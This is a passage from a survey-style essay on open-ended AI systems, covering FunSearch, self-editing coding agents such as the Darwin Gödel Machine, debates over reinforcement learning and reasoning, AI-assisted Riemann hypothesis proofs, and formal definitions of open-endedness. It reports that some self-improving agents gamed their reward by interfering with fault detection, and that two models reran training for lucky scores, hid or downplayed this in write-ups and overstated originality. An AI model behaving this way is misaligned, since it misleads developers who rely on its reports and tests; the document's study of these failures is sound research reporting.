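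FunSearch also improved a more general result, about how the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions *n*. Its size grows roughly like *C*^*n*, where the exact value of the constant *C* is unknown, and FunSearch raised the proven lower bound on *C* from 2.2180 to 2.2202. *X-evolve* (2025) describes a later system that also uses a language model. The system first matched FunSearch's bound, which is weak evidence of ability because newer models may have seen FunSearch's programs in training. It then searched larger cases that FunSearch had not explored and raised the bound to 2.2203.

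A different construction produced much larger gains. In *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, Lu (2026) proved that *C* is greater than 2.2292, improving on the previous best lower bound of 2.22175. FunSearch and X-evolve had both searched for patterns that combine small sets into large ones, and the usual constructions of this kind require the small sets to be free of forbidden triples. Lu allowed such triples in the seven-dimensional building blocks and used a system of coloured positions to keep them out of the final set. This raised the bound by about 0.0075, compared with 0.0001 from further searching in the old space. It is only one case, but it clearly shows a fixed space with little left to find and better results just outside it.

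AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can work in any programming language, whereas FunSearch concentrates on Python. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) cites as an example its progress on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a member of the first and a member of the second occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, but {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce every difference only once. AlphaEvolve wrote code that improved the upper bound on how often the most common difference has to occur when *n* is large. AI systems have since gone far beyond improving such bounds, and in 2026 they proved famous open problems.

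FunSearch could change only the priority function, while AlphaEvolve could change larger programs. People supplied the problem and the scoring program for both. A candidate program could define its own helper functions, but neither system had a separate step, like DreamCoder's abstraction phase, for choosing which helpers to keep for other problems.

### An agent that edits its own code

DreamCoder's search procedure stayed the same as its library grew. In 2003, Schmidhuber had proposed a program without this restriction, the *Gödel machine*, which could rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

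Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model a programming task and two tools. One tool runs commands and the other views and edits files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats three steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own performance on a benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
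3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing an exact piece of text, whereas the original tool handled only whole files. They also learned to make several attempts and choose the best.

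These tools are definable primitives, since they can be written out in Python. DreamCoder keeps a function because it shortens programs, while here a tool is kept if agents that have it do well. The tools also helped when the agent ran on a newer language model than the one used to develop them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. Improvements carried over less well between some benchmarks. The best agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original.

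The archive also helped. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their own parents, much as the harmful mutation preceded EQU in Avida. A version that always built on its latest agent did worse, and so did one in which the original agent made all the changes. The news site The Decoder reports that one SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped develop the system, reports that some agents rewarded for correcting a fault gamed the measure by interfering with how the developers detected the fault. The developers noticed because the archive records every change. Sakana AI has since said that one problem it met in two years of building such systems was changes that pass benchmarks but fail in real use.

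The agents could rewrite their tools, their instructions to the language model and their workflow, but not the model itself, the benchmarks, or the rules that decided which agents were kept and which became parents.

### Changing the improver and the judge

Later systems loosened some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has a different rule for choosing parents. This rule, which the agents still can't change, scores each agent on the combined record of that agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants 20 of 60, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its descendants 36 of 60. A did better individually, but the combined rate is 37% for A and 57% for B, so the system would usually choose B.

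The Darwin Gödel Machine had another fixed part, a procedure that turned an agent's test results into an instruction for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements in one program that can edit all its own code. Its coding gains were similar to the original system's. Its typical score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from zero to 71%, while an existing hand-designed reviewer scored 63%. The zero is misleading because the first agent did not give its answers in the required format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task scored 59%, and the difference from 71% was not statistically significant.

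The clearest evidence that hyperagents had become better at making improvements came from a new task, grading Olympiad-level mathematics. Hyperagents that had developed on paper reviews and robot training produced much better graders, while the original improver typically made no progress in 50 rounds. The evolved hyperagents had added features such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues stress that they have not shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. The language model, tasks and scoring stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments.

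*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also replace the AI evaluator that scores its agents. The system divides the search into periods. During each period, one evaluator scores all the agents while possible replacements develop alongside them. At the end of the period, the system tests the evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. If a replacement does better than the current evaluator, it takes over, and the system erases every score that depended on the old one.

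On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, this system solved 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar system with fixed evaluators. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 112, which suggests a difference of eight attempts, so luck could explain much of it. But this system also led when the underlying model had more time to reason, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

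Results are harder to interpret when there is no objective test. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the papers by the system's best writer, versus 21.8% for the comparison system. One reviewer accepted only 5% of that writer's papers and another accepted 86%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel.

The agents, the evaluators and the code that improves them can all change in this system, but the scoring framework and the examples with known answers are fixed. The fixed examples keep evaluators from drifting towards whatever the agents produce. In some runs, evaluators also earned credit for rejecting work that an earlier evaluator had accepted, which made paper reviewers less lenient towards AI-written papers. But a new evaluator is still judged largely on how well it matches judgements that people have already made. That part of its score would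 not reward it for recognising a concept that becomes useful only in tasks nobody has written yet.

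## Whether language models go beyond recombination, 2025 and 2026

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite their own tools, but all of that code came from a language model they could not change. How far such agents can go therefore depends partly on the model. A language model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large amount of human text, so it may only be able to rearrange what people have already written. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this second stage teaches the model anything new or only makes it more likely to do what it could already do.

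### Many attempts at the same problem

The dispute is largely about a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Researchers average this over a set of problems. Suppose a base model, one without reinforcement learning, has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45% of the set on average and the base model solves 5%. With 14 attempts, the base model overtakes the trained model, 51% to 50%. With 100 attempts, the base model solves 99% and the trained model still solves 50%.

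In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models. On mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better than their base models with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when *k* was large, often in the tens or hundreds. The trained models' solutions were also fairly probable under the base models. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had sharpened abilities the base models already had, but had also removed a few of them.

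The training method makes this plausible. The program samples several attempts at each problem and raises the probability of those that succeed. Because probabilities add up to one, other approaches become less likely, including some that would have worked on different problems. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, fewer than 1% of batches of eight attempts contain a success to reinforce.

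A large *k* also makes it easier to succeed by luck, though. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is much less likely. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. On AIME problems, the trained model then stayed ahead as *k* grew. This is not decisive, because a language model judged the reasoning, but some of the base models' apparent ability in mathematics probably came from guessing.

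Karan and Du (2025) tested the sharpening idea more directly in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They left the base model's weights unchanged and sampled text in a way that favoured whole passages to which the model assigned high probability. On several benchmarks, single attempts were nearly as good as those of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and on some they were better. On those benchmarks, at least, the base model must already have had most of the ability that training appeared to add.

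### Longer training and nested functions

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that earlier studies had trained models too briefly and on too few kinds of problem. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To stop it settling early on a few approaches, they penalised it for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, which they replaced from time to time with the current model.

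On some of the puzzles, the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model nearly always succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well, training barely raised the many-attempt score or even lowered it, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. A model can also fail a puzzle because it misunderstands the required format, so a jump from zero doesn't always mean it has learned a new kind of reasoning.

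*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described a cleaner test, using made-up functions that alter strings of letters. The functions had meaningless names so that the model could not have met them before. The model first learned what each function did. Reinforcement learning on problems with two nested functions then enabled it to solve deeper nestings that it had not practised. Neither training on single functions nor imitating correct solutions to the nested problems had this effect. As *k*, the number of attempts allowed per problem, grew, the trained model's lead shrank on shallow problems but widened on deep ones.

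The two sides can disagree about the same model because the effect of training can look like sharpening on single steps but like a new ability on whole problems. Suppose a solution has 30 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will complete the solution in about 21% of attempts.

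Neither side can settle the matter by showing that the base model could never produce the solution, because a language model normally gives every string of text at least a tiny probability. With enough attempts, it would eventually write any solution that fits within its length limit. This resembles the argument that a universal programming language already contains every program. It is more useful to compare how many attempts each model needs. If training only sharpens the base model's output distribution, better sampling from the base model should close the gap with a reasonable amount of computing, even on long problems. The number of attempts the base model needs should instead grow exponentially with the depth of the problem if training teaches the model to combine skills, and the trained model should still solve problems at depths it was not trained on. A fair test would also have to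 account for the computing used in training and what the model had seen beforehand.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) met the last requirement in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch on artificial problems. Reinforcement learning improved results even when the models were allowed 128 attempts at each problem, but only when the problems were slightly beyond what the models could already do. On problems they had already mastered, it only made them more likely to produce solutions they could already find. Skills carried over to a new setting only if the earlier training had included at least a little of that setting.

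The evidence supports both accounts, for different problems, but even the account more favorable to the models describes recombination. The model that learned to nest functions had already learned each function, and it became able to combine them in ways it couldn't before.

### Asking models for an invention

Owen and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new way of training a language model. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper about that method.

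OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training considerably, and adjusting for that and excluding gains from outside the task's rules reduces the figure to 15%. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced a technique that did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol did not mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups also overstated how original the methods were.

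Results from two newer models suggest that the earlier models may have lacked research skill as well as imagination. The human method was probably in both newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra based its entry on a partial reconstruction of the method and got the highest score among the models, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so knowing the idea was not enough to get its full benefit. The comparison also covers only one human method, which people had written up because it worked.

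Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, tried to measure novelty separately from success. They ran agents on ten past machine-learning competitions, each with between 877 and 3,747 published human solutions. For each agent solution, their program found the most similar human ones, and GPT-5 rated how much the agent's approach differed from them, from 0 for routine to 4 for transformational. GPT-5's ratings agreed fairly well with people's ratings of a sample of solutions on a related question, how much each attempt differed from the agent's own earlier ones.

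| Source of solutions | Average novelty (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Human bronze medallists | 0.29 |
| Human silver medallists | 0.52 |
| Human gold medallists | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B, a smaller model | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |

Among people, those who won better medals had more novel solutions. GPT-5's solutions were almost twice as novel as the gold medallists', but only 17 of its 80 runs (21.25%) reached medal level. When it moved to a more novel approach, its score was about as likely to fall as to rise. In one run, on cassava leaf diseases, it reached a novelty of 4 by its fourth solution. It spent the rest of the run refining that approach and got the same accuracy six times in a row.

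The comparison with medallists is a little unfair, because Bhushan and colleagues selected people who had won medals and used solutions they had submitted after the competition, when they could borrow from everyone else's. That would make the solutions both better and less novel. The last row of the table is also a reason to be cautious about the scale, since a solution to the wrong problem scores highest. But the finding that novelty did not help GPT-5 doesn't depend on the medallists. Early programs for predicate invention had much the same problem.

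GPT-5 is now well over a year old, and both of Epoch's original models have successors. Newer systems have been tested on mathematics, a harder test where a computer can check the result.

### Old ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. A standard formula estimates the number of primes up to a number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate grows hardly faster than the square root of *x*. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis allows the error to grow like *x*^θ, where θ is some fixed number below 1. For *x* = 10^20, ignoring slowly growing factors, the full hypothesis limits the error to about 10^10, while a quasi-Riemann result with θ = 0.9 would limit it to about 10^18.

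On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis along with 376 other results. Mathematicians had long expected that any proof would need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists who analyzed the proof found it needed no new concepts and instead used hidden connections between existing ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered.

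This is the best-documented case of recombination in top-level mathematics, because experts on those techniques examined the proof. Dunn and Radziwiłł may tend to notice their own methods in it, but they also had the most to gain from finding something they did not recognise.

The result also bears on claims that an open problem needs a new concept. Experts usually make such claims because many good mathematicians have tried the existing concepts and failed. But those mathematicians have tried only a tiny share of the possible combinations, so their failure doesn't show whether a concept is missing or a working combination hasn't been found yet.

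### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it only as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

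The proof was hard to read. It ran to 17.4 million lines in more than 175,000 files, only one of which contained comments, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Volunteers found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools that the argument needs. Many of these are established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean, so most of the code translates existing mathematics.

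*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components. The difficulty is concentrated in one estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The hypothesis then follows from this bound by fairly standard analysis. If the proof contains a new concept, it is most likely in the estimate.

Alpöge describes the argument as descended from one that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem about curves over finite number systems. To limit the number of points on a curve, Stepanov constructed a function that is zero many times over at each point, in the way that (*x* − 3)² is zero twice at 3. A function of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if the function is zero ten times at each point, there can be at most 100 points.

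Stepanov's method uses derivatives to show that a zero is repeated. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so the method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes. The new proof instead uses *theta lifts*, an established way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another with a different symmetry. The proof applies a long chain of them, and each one adds some divisibility by primes, much as each repeat of a zero strengthened Stepanov's limit.

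A longer chain gives a larger gain, but the penalty for controlling it grows with the square of its length. In a toy version of this trade-off, a chain of *m* lifts limits the error in counting primes to *x*/*m* + *m*. For *x* = 1,000,000, the limit is 100,010 with a chain of 10, 2,000 with a chain of 1,000, and 100,010 again with a chain of 100,000. The best length is the square root of *x*, which gives a limit of the same order, as the hypothesis requires. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that length and calls it the line that would astonish other mathematicians.

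### Looking for a new concept

Using theta lifts to imitate repeated zeros is the proof's strongest candidate so far for a new concept, though it is probably better described as a new function for an old tool. Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument both already existed, but nobody seems to have developed theta lifts to do what Stepanov's argument does. Alpöge also mentions a simple new idea that he had seen in a toy version of the problem. He is hardly a neutral judge, but he gives Claude generous credit for the rest.

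Other mathematicians have mostly recognised existing material in the proof. Terence Tao's preliminary impression was that it draws on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which links number theory to symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that "it basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". Neither mathematician credits the proof with a new concept in these comments.

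These readings are early, however. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since written two guides to the proof, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear about it. Two weeks is a short time to recognise a new concept, and its value may become clear only through later use, as it did with entropy. It is therefore much better established that the quasi-Riemann proof lacks a new concept than that this one does.

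Deleting unused parts would have removed at most about 8% of the code, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile. Jay reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, then rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines. They also produced a version of about 300,000 lines with explanations for human readers.

The proof shrank by a factor of more than 200, which could reflect a good concept or just the removal of detours, and it had many detours. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted inflating the written version to more than 250,000 pages as a joke. The real length was 60,000 pages, and he expected most of those to be unnecessary. Jay uses the larger figure to estimate that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The same calculation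 with 60,000 pages gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because compact code fits more into each line, but a few hundred pages would be an ordinary length for a major proof.

Neither version contains a concept that is undefinable in terms of what Lean already had. The original library depends directly only on Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, and adds no assumptions, so every concept in it can be traced back through definitions to existing ones. Adding definitions doesn't change which existing statements can be proved, so the Riemann hypothesis was already provable from Mathlib's foundations without new definitions, although the proof might have been far too long for anyone to write down. Mathematicians can hope to find a new primitive that is definable and worth having.

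De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and claim that an argument is not a proof unless people can share it and learn something from it. This definition seems too demanding, since the theorem is true and anyone can now rely on it. But they are right that understanding matters, and in this case understanding the proof is what would reveal a new concept. Tao has called for more effort to find a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". If the 17 million lines contain a new concept, that effort is the most likely way to find it.

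### The argument that agents cannot transform a domain

In April 2026, before any of these proofs, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argued in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that language-model agents can be creative in Boden's combinational and exploratory senses but can't yet be transformational. An agent chooses each action by predicting what is likely to come next, so it follows the patterns it has learned. The tools its developers give it reflect how people already understand the domain, and any tools it writes come from the same model, so they have the same limits. The one exception they allow is further training that happens to push the model away from human patterns.

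They distinguish looking between the examples one has seen, looking beyond them, and *hyperpolation*, which means leaving the dimensions in which the examples lie. In the garden, the first two would cover new combinations of dryness and daylight, and the third would require someone to think of frost. They also say models can prove theorems from established premises but can't form original premises from experience.

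On this view, the Riemann proof, though spectacular, is not a counterexample, because it is a deduction from established premises. Franceschelli and Musolesi had already discussed a smaller case, in which GPT-5.2 found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern, and they classed it as extrapolation.

The argument from prediction is weak, though. A language model gives some probability to every text, including one that sets out a new concept, so sampling from a model of human language makes new concepts rare but doesn't rule them out. Reinforcement learning changes how rare they are. Franceschelli and Musolesi's exception for further training therefore covers nearly all leading models, since developers now train them with reinforcement learning. The nested-function experiment shows that such training can make previously almost unreachable arrangements common. Whether it can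 do the same for a good new concept is an open question, and the nature of prediction doesn't settle it.

Their examples of what would count are more useful than the argument. They include a new programming paradigm, an unprecedented artistic style and a new non-Euclidean geometry. The geometry example shows that transforming a domain doesn't require a primitive that can't be defined in existing terms. Mathematicians can construct the best-known non-Euclidean geometry inside Euclidean geometry by drawing a circle and treating certain arcs within it as "straight lines", so everything in the new geometry can be defined in the old one. It transformed mathematics because it made people give up a belief about what geometry had to be. A system that works entirely in Lean could in principle transform mathematics in the same way.

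No such result is on record for a language model. Franceschelli and Musolesi suspect that nobody can design a general test for one, which seems right, because whoever set the test would first have to think of the missing dimension. Epoch's test avoids this problem by using an invention that people had already made, so it can show only whether a model can match what people have done.

Cao and Yang reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. They placed no existing system at their top level, which requires a system to revise its own verifier. The later proofs don't change this, because Lean's rules stayed fixed and people had chosen the theorem. But the proofs fit Cao and Yang's scheme awkwardly. When a library grows by millions of lines, with later parts built on earlier definitions, its vocabulary grows much as DreamCoder's did, even if people had worked out most of the concepts long before.

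### How far old concepts reach

The difference between the successful Riemann proof and the failed inventions in machine learning may have little to do with concepts and more to do with feedback. For the 30-step solution, a model that gets each step right half the time needs about a billion attempts if it learns only at the end whether the whole solution worked. If a checker reports after each step, the model needs about two attempts per step, or 60 in all. Lean can check each step this way, but it can't determine whether a correct step is useful, so somebody still has to choose the direction, and Alpöge did some of that. In Epoch's task, the feedback came from long and noisy training runs, and the models learned to exploit the noise.

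Recombination has led to progress on the most famous open problem in mathematics, with a person helping to guide the work and a computer checking the proof. It may have done so without any new concepts, though number theorists will need more time to be sure. Mathematicians who thought the quasi-Riemann hypothesis lay beyond existing ideas were wrong about how much could be done with those ideas, and there is little reason to trust similar judgements about other problems where a computer can check the work. The result doesn't justify the same confidence in fields where progress depends on measuring something nobody has thought to measure, because every proof in Lean starts from existing definitions, and none of the 2026 results tested whether a model can notice that something is missing from its data.

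## Predicting what such a system will find

Predicting what an open-ended system will find is difficult in much the same way as writing a test for a new concept, and one recent definition makes this difficulty part of what "open-ended" means. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the term using a hypothetical observer who watches a system produce a series of results and keeps trying to predict the later ones.

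### Hard to predict, but easier with more history

Suppose the observer has seen the results up to time *t* and predicts the result at a later time *T*. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the size of the error, and E for its average over any chance events in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
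- **Learnability:** for every *T* and every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Whatever an observer knows now, for any future result there will be a later one that is harder to predict. But seeing more of the history makes any given result easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who reads another laboratory's papers. Someone who stopped reading years ago may find each new paper more surprising than the last, but a student who has kept up will find the new papers easier to follow.

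Random noise can fail on either novelty or learnability. Suppose a machine prints random numbers scattered around a fixed average with a variance of 1, and the observer always guesses the average of the numbers so far. After *t* numbers, the expected squared error of the next guess is 1 + 1/*t*, which is 2 after one number, 1.1 after ten and 1.01 after a hundred. This noise is learnable, but it fails on novelty because the thousandth number is no harder to predict than the eleventh. If someone keeps switching the machine to a new and unrelated kind of noise, it fails on learnability, because the old kinds don't help the observer predict the next one.

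A finite list also fails on novelty. If a system can only show ten pictures in a set order, one of the remaining pictures is the hardest for the observer to predict, so no later picture is harder.

A system that searches an infinite fixed space can meet both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions for open-endedness. For example, a walker on an endless row of numbered tiles might toss a coin before each step to decide between left and right. At time *t*, the best prediction of the walker's position at a later time *T* is its current position, and the expected squared error is *T* − *t*. As the conditions require, this error grows as *T* gets later and shrinks as the observer sees more of the walk. But every tile was there from the start, and nobody would call the walker's next position a discovery. Hughes and colleagues intended learnability to capture what makes results interesting, but this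 example suggests that it does so only loosely.

Hughes and colleagues' first example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which searches within fixed rules. It kept producing players that beat people who had studied its earlier versions. Go has fewer than 10^173 board positions, so the surprises must eventually run out, and an observer who knew perfect play would find none. To account for this, Hughes and colleagues call a system *finitely* open-ended up to some time horizon. They put the horizon at about a month of training for AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on variations of tasks in a 3D world. They also expect POET to level off once its walkers can cross every kind of terrain its settings allow.

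*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) says that its training method meets the definition too. The method repeatedly generates new teammates that an agent cooperates with badly, then trains the agent to work with them. The observer here is the agent itself, and one test environment is Overcooked, a cooking game whose rules never change.

So the definition doesn't separate systems that search a fixed space from systems that construct a new one, though other definitions try to. Hegelich and colleagues argue that a system can keep improving its predictions in a fixed language without gaining any ability to build another. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) adopts a definition from Banzhaf and colleagues, which requires changes to the model of the system or to the concepts behind the model. Readers therefore have to check which definition of "open-ended"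 a paper uses.

### The information behind a better reward

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object to the earlier definitions because the coin-tossing walker never gets better at anything. They study *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward, like a gambler choosing among slot machines.

Their central quantity is the *bit-equivalent* of a reward, the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action with at least that expected reward. In symbols,

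B_ρ = smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward of A is at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A for the chosen action, and I for the amount of information A carries about θ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the average bit-equivalent of its rewards growing in proportion to time.

With 1,024 possible actions, 10 bits are enough to name any of them, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed 10 and the environment isn't open-ended. An environment can have infinitely many actions and unbounded reward and still not be open-ended. Suppose an agent faces an endless row of slot machines whose average payouts are drawn independently from the same bell curve. For any payout, some machine has a higher average, so the reward has no upper limit. But after a million pulls, the agent has tried at most a million machines, so naming the best one takes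 about 20 bits, and another million pulls add only one more bit.

Zhu and Van Roy do construct an environment that qualifies. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent can turn on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values plus some noise. Only about one switch in six has a positive value. An agent that knew the values of the first 1,200 switches could earn about 100 on average by turning on only the positive ones. Turning on all 1,200 would lose about 1,200 on average. To earn another 100, the agent would have to learn the values of roughly 1,200 more switches.

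Some standard algorithms fail here because they either try too many unknown switches at once or never look beyond a fixed number of them. The successful algorithm gradually extends the part of the row it considers. A variant with yes-or-no rewards is also open-ended, so open-endedness doesn't require unbounded reward.

This definition comes closer to what people usually want from a learning system, but it doesn't single out new representations either. Every action is a finite pattern of switches, and the designer can describe the whole set in a sentence before the agent starts. Zhu and Van Roy also acknowledge that the definition covers only bandits, so it doesn't yet apply to an agent whose actions change its surroundings.

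### Why forecasts fail

Predicting what a system will find may take more computation than a forecaster has. Stephen Wolfram popularised the idea of *computational irreducibility*, which is that the behaviour of some systems, including very simple ones, can't be known without simulating every step. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) calls the idea misleading because a system can be unpredictable in detail and predictable at a coarser scale. Nobody can follow every molecule of air in a room, but the gas law gives a simple relation between the air's pressure, volume and temperature. This objection works for coarse questions, such as what the pressure will be, but predicting which new tool a program will write is often more like predicting where one molecule will be.

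*Undecidability* is a stricter limit, because more computing power doesn't remove it. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, proved a theorem about evolving systems under these assumptions:

- A computable rule fixes every state, given the starting state and the time, with no randomness.
- The system has infinitely many possible states and never repeats itself.
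- The researcher measures complexity in one of three ways, all of which rate random strings as simple.

If the complexity of such a system keeps growing, with only small drops along the way, then the system is undecidable. No algorithm can work out in every case when states of the required complexity will appear. Without the limit on drops, a program that prints every string in order would count as open-ended evolution when complexity is measured as Kolmogorov complexity.

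The theorem concerns questions about the system's whole future. Anyone can find out what the system will be doing at step one million by running it for a million steps. The theorem also applies only to systems with infinitely many possible states, and a computer with one gigabyte of memory has only 2^8,000,000,000. Without outside input, such a computer must eventually repeat a state, so someone with unlimited time could answer any question about its future. For real machines, the practical obstacle is the amount of computation required.

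In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) used the theorem to guide a search for mechanisms that keep a system producing novelty. They simulated networks of 100 on/off units and gave high scores to those that kept moving between several long-lasting cycles. Random switching between sets of rules did best in sparsely connected networks that updated every unit at once. In less regular networks that updated units in random order, the same mechanism scored close to zero. The results don't test the theorem, because ordinary networks of this size have a finite number of states (2^100) and the switching adds randomness. López-Díaz and colleagues also note that they fixed the units and states in advance, so their score can't detect new variables.

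A forecast can also fail because the forecaster has no category for what the system will find. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) argues that people in the 11th century couldn't have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house. They would have understood using river water, but they lacked the facts that explain why an air conditioner works. Yudkowsky adds that a system can surprise people without being cleverer than they are, if it searches possibilities that they find hard to think about. He writes that most stories about surprising algorithms can be seen this way.

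If a fixed space is large, running the system ahead to see what it finds takes too much computation. An infinite space that contains every program also raises undecidable questions. A forecaster can lack a category in a fixed space too, but could in principle define it from the code and the rules. A gardener who has only records of dryness and daylight can't define frost from them. In Cariani's test, the gardener's case is the one in which the observer has to add an independent category. The original two-sensor controller poses none of these problems, because it has only 16 rules, which anyone can check.

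### Hide-and-seek in a simulator

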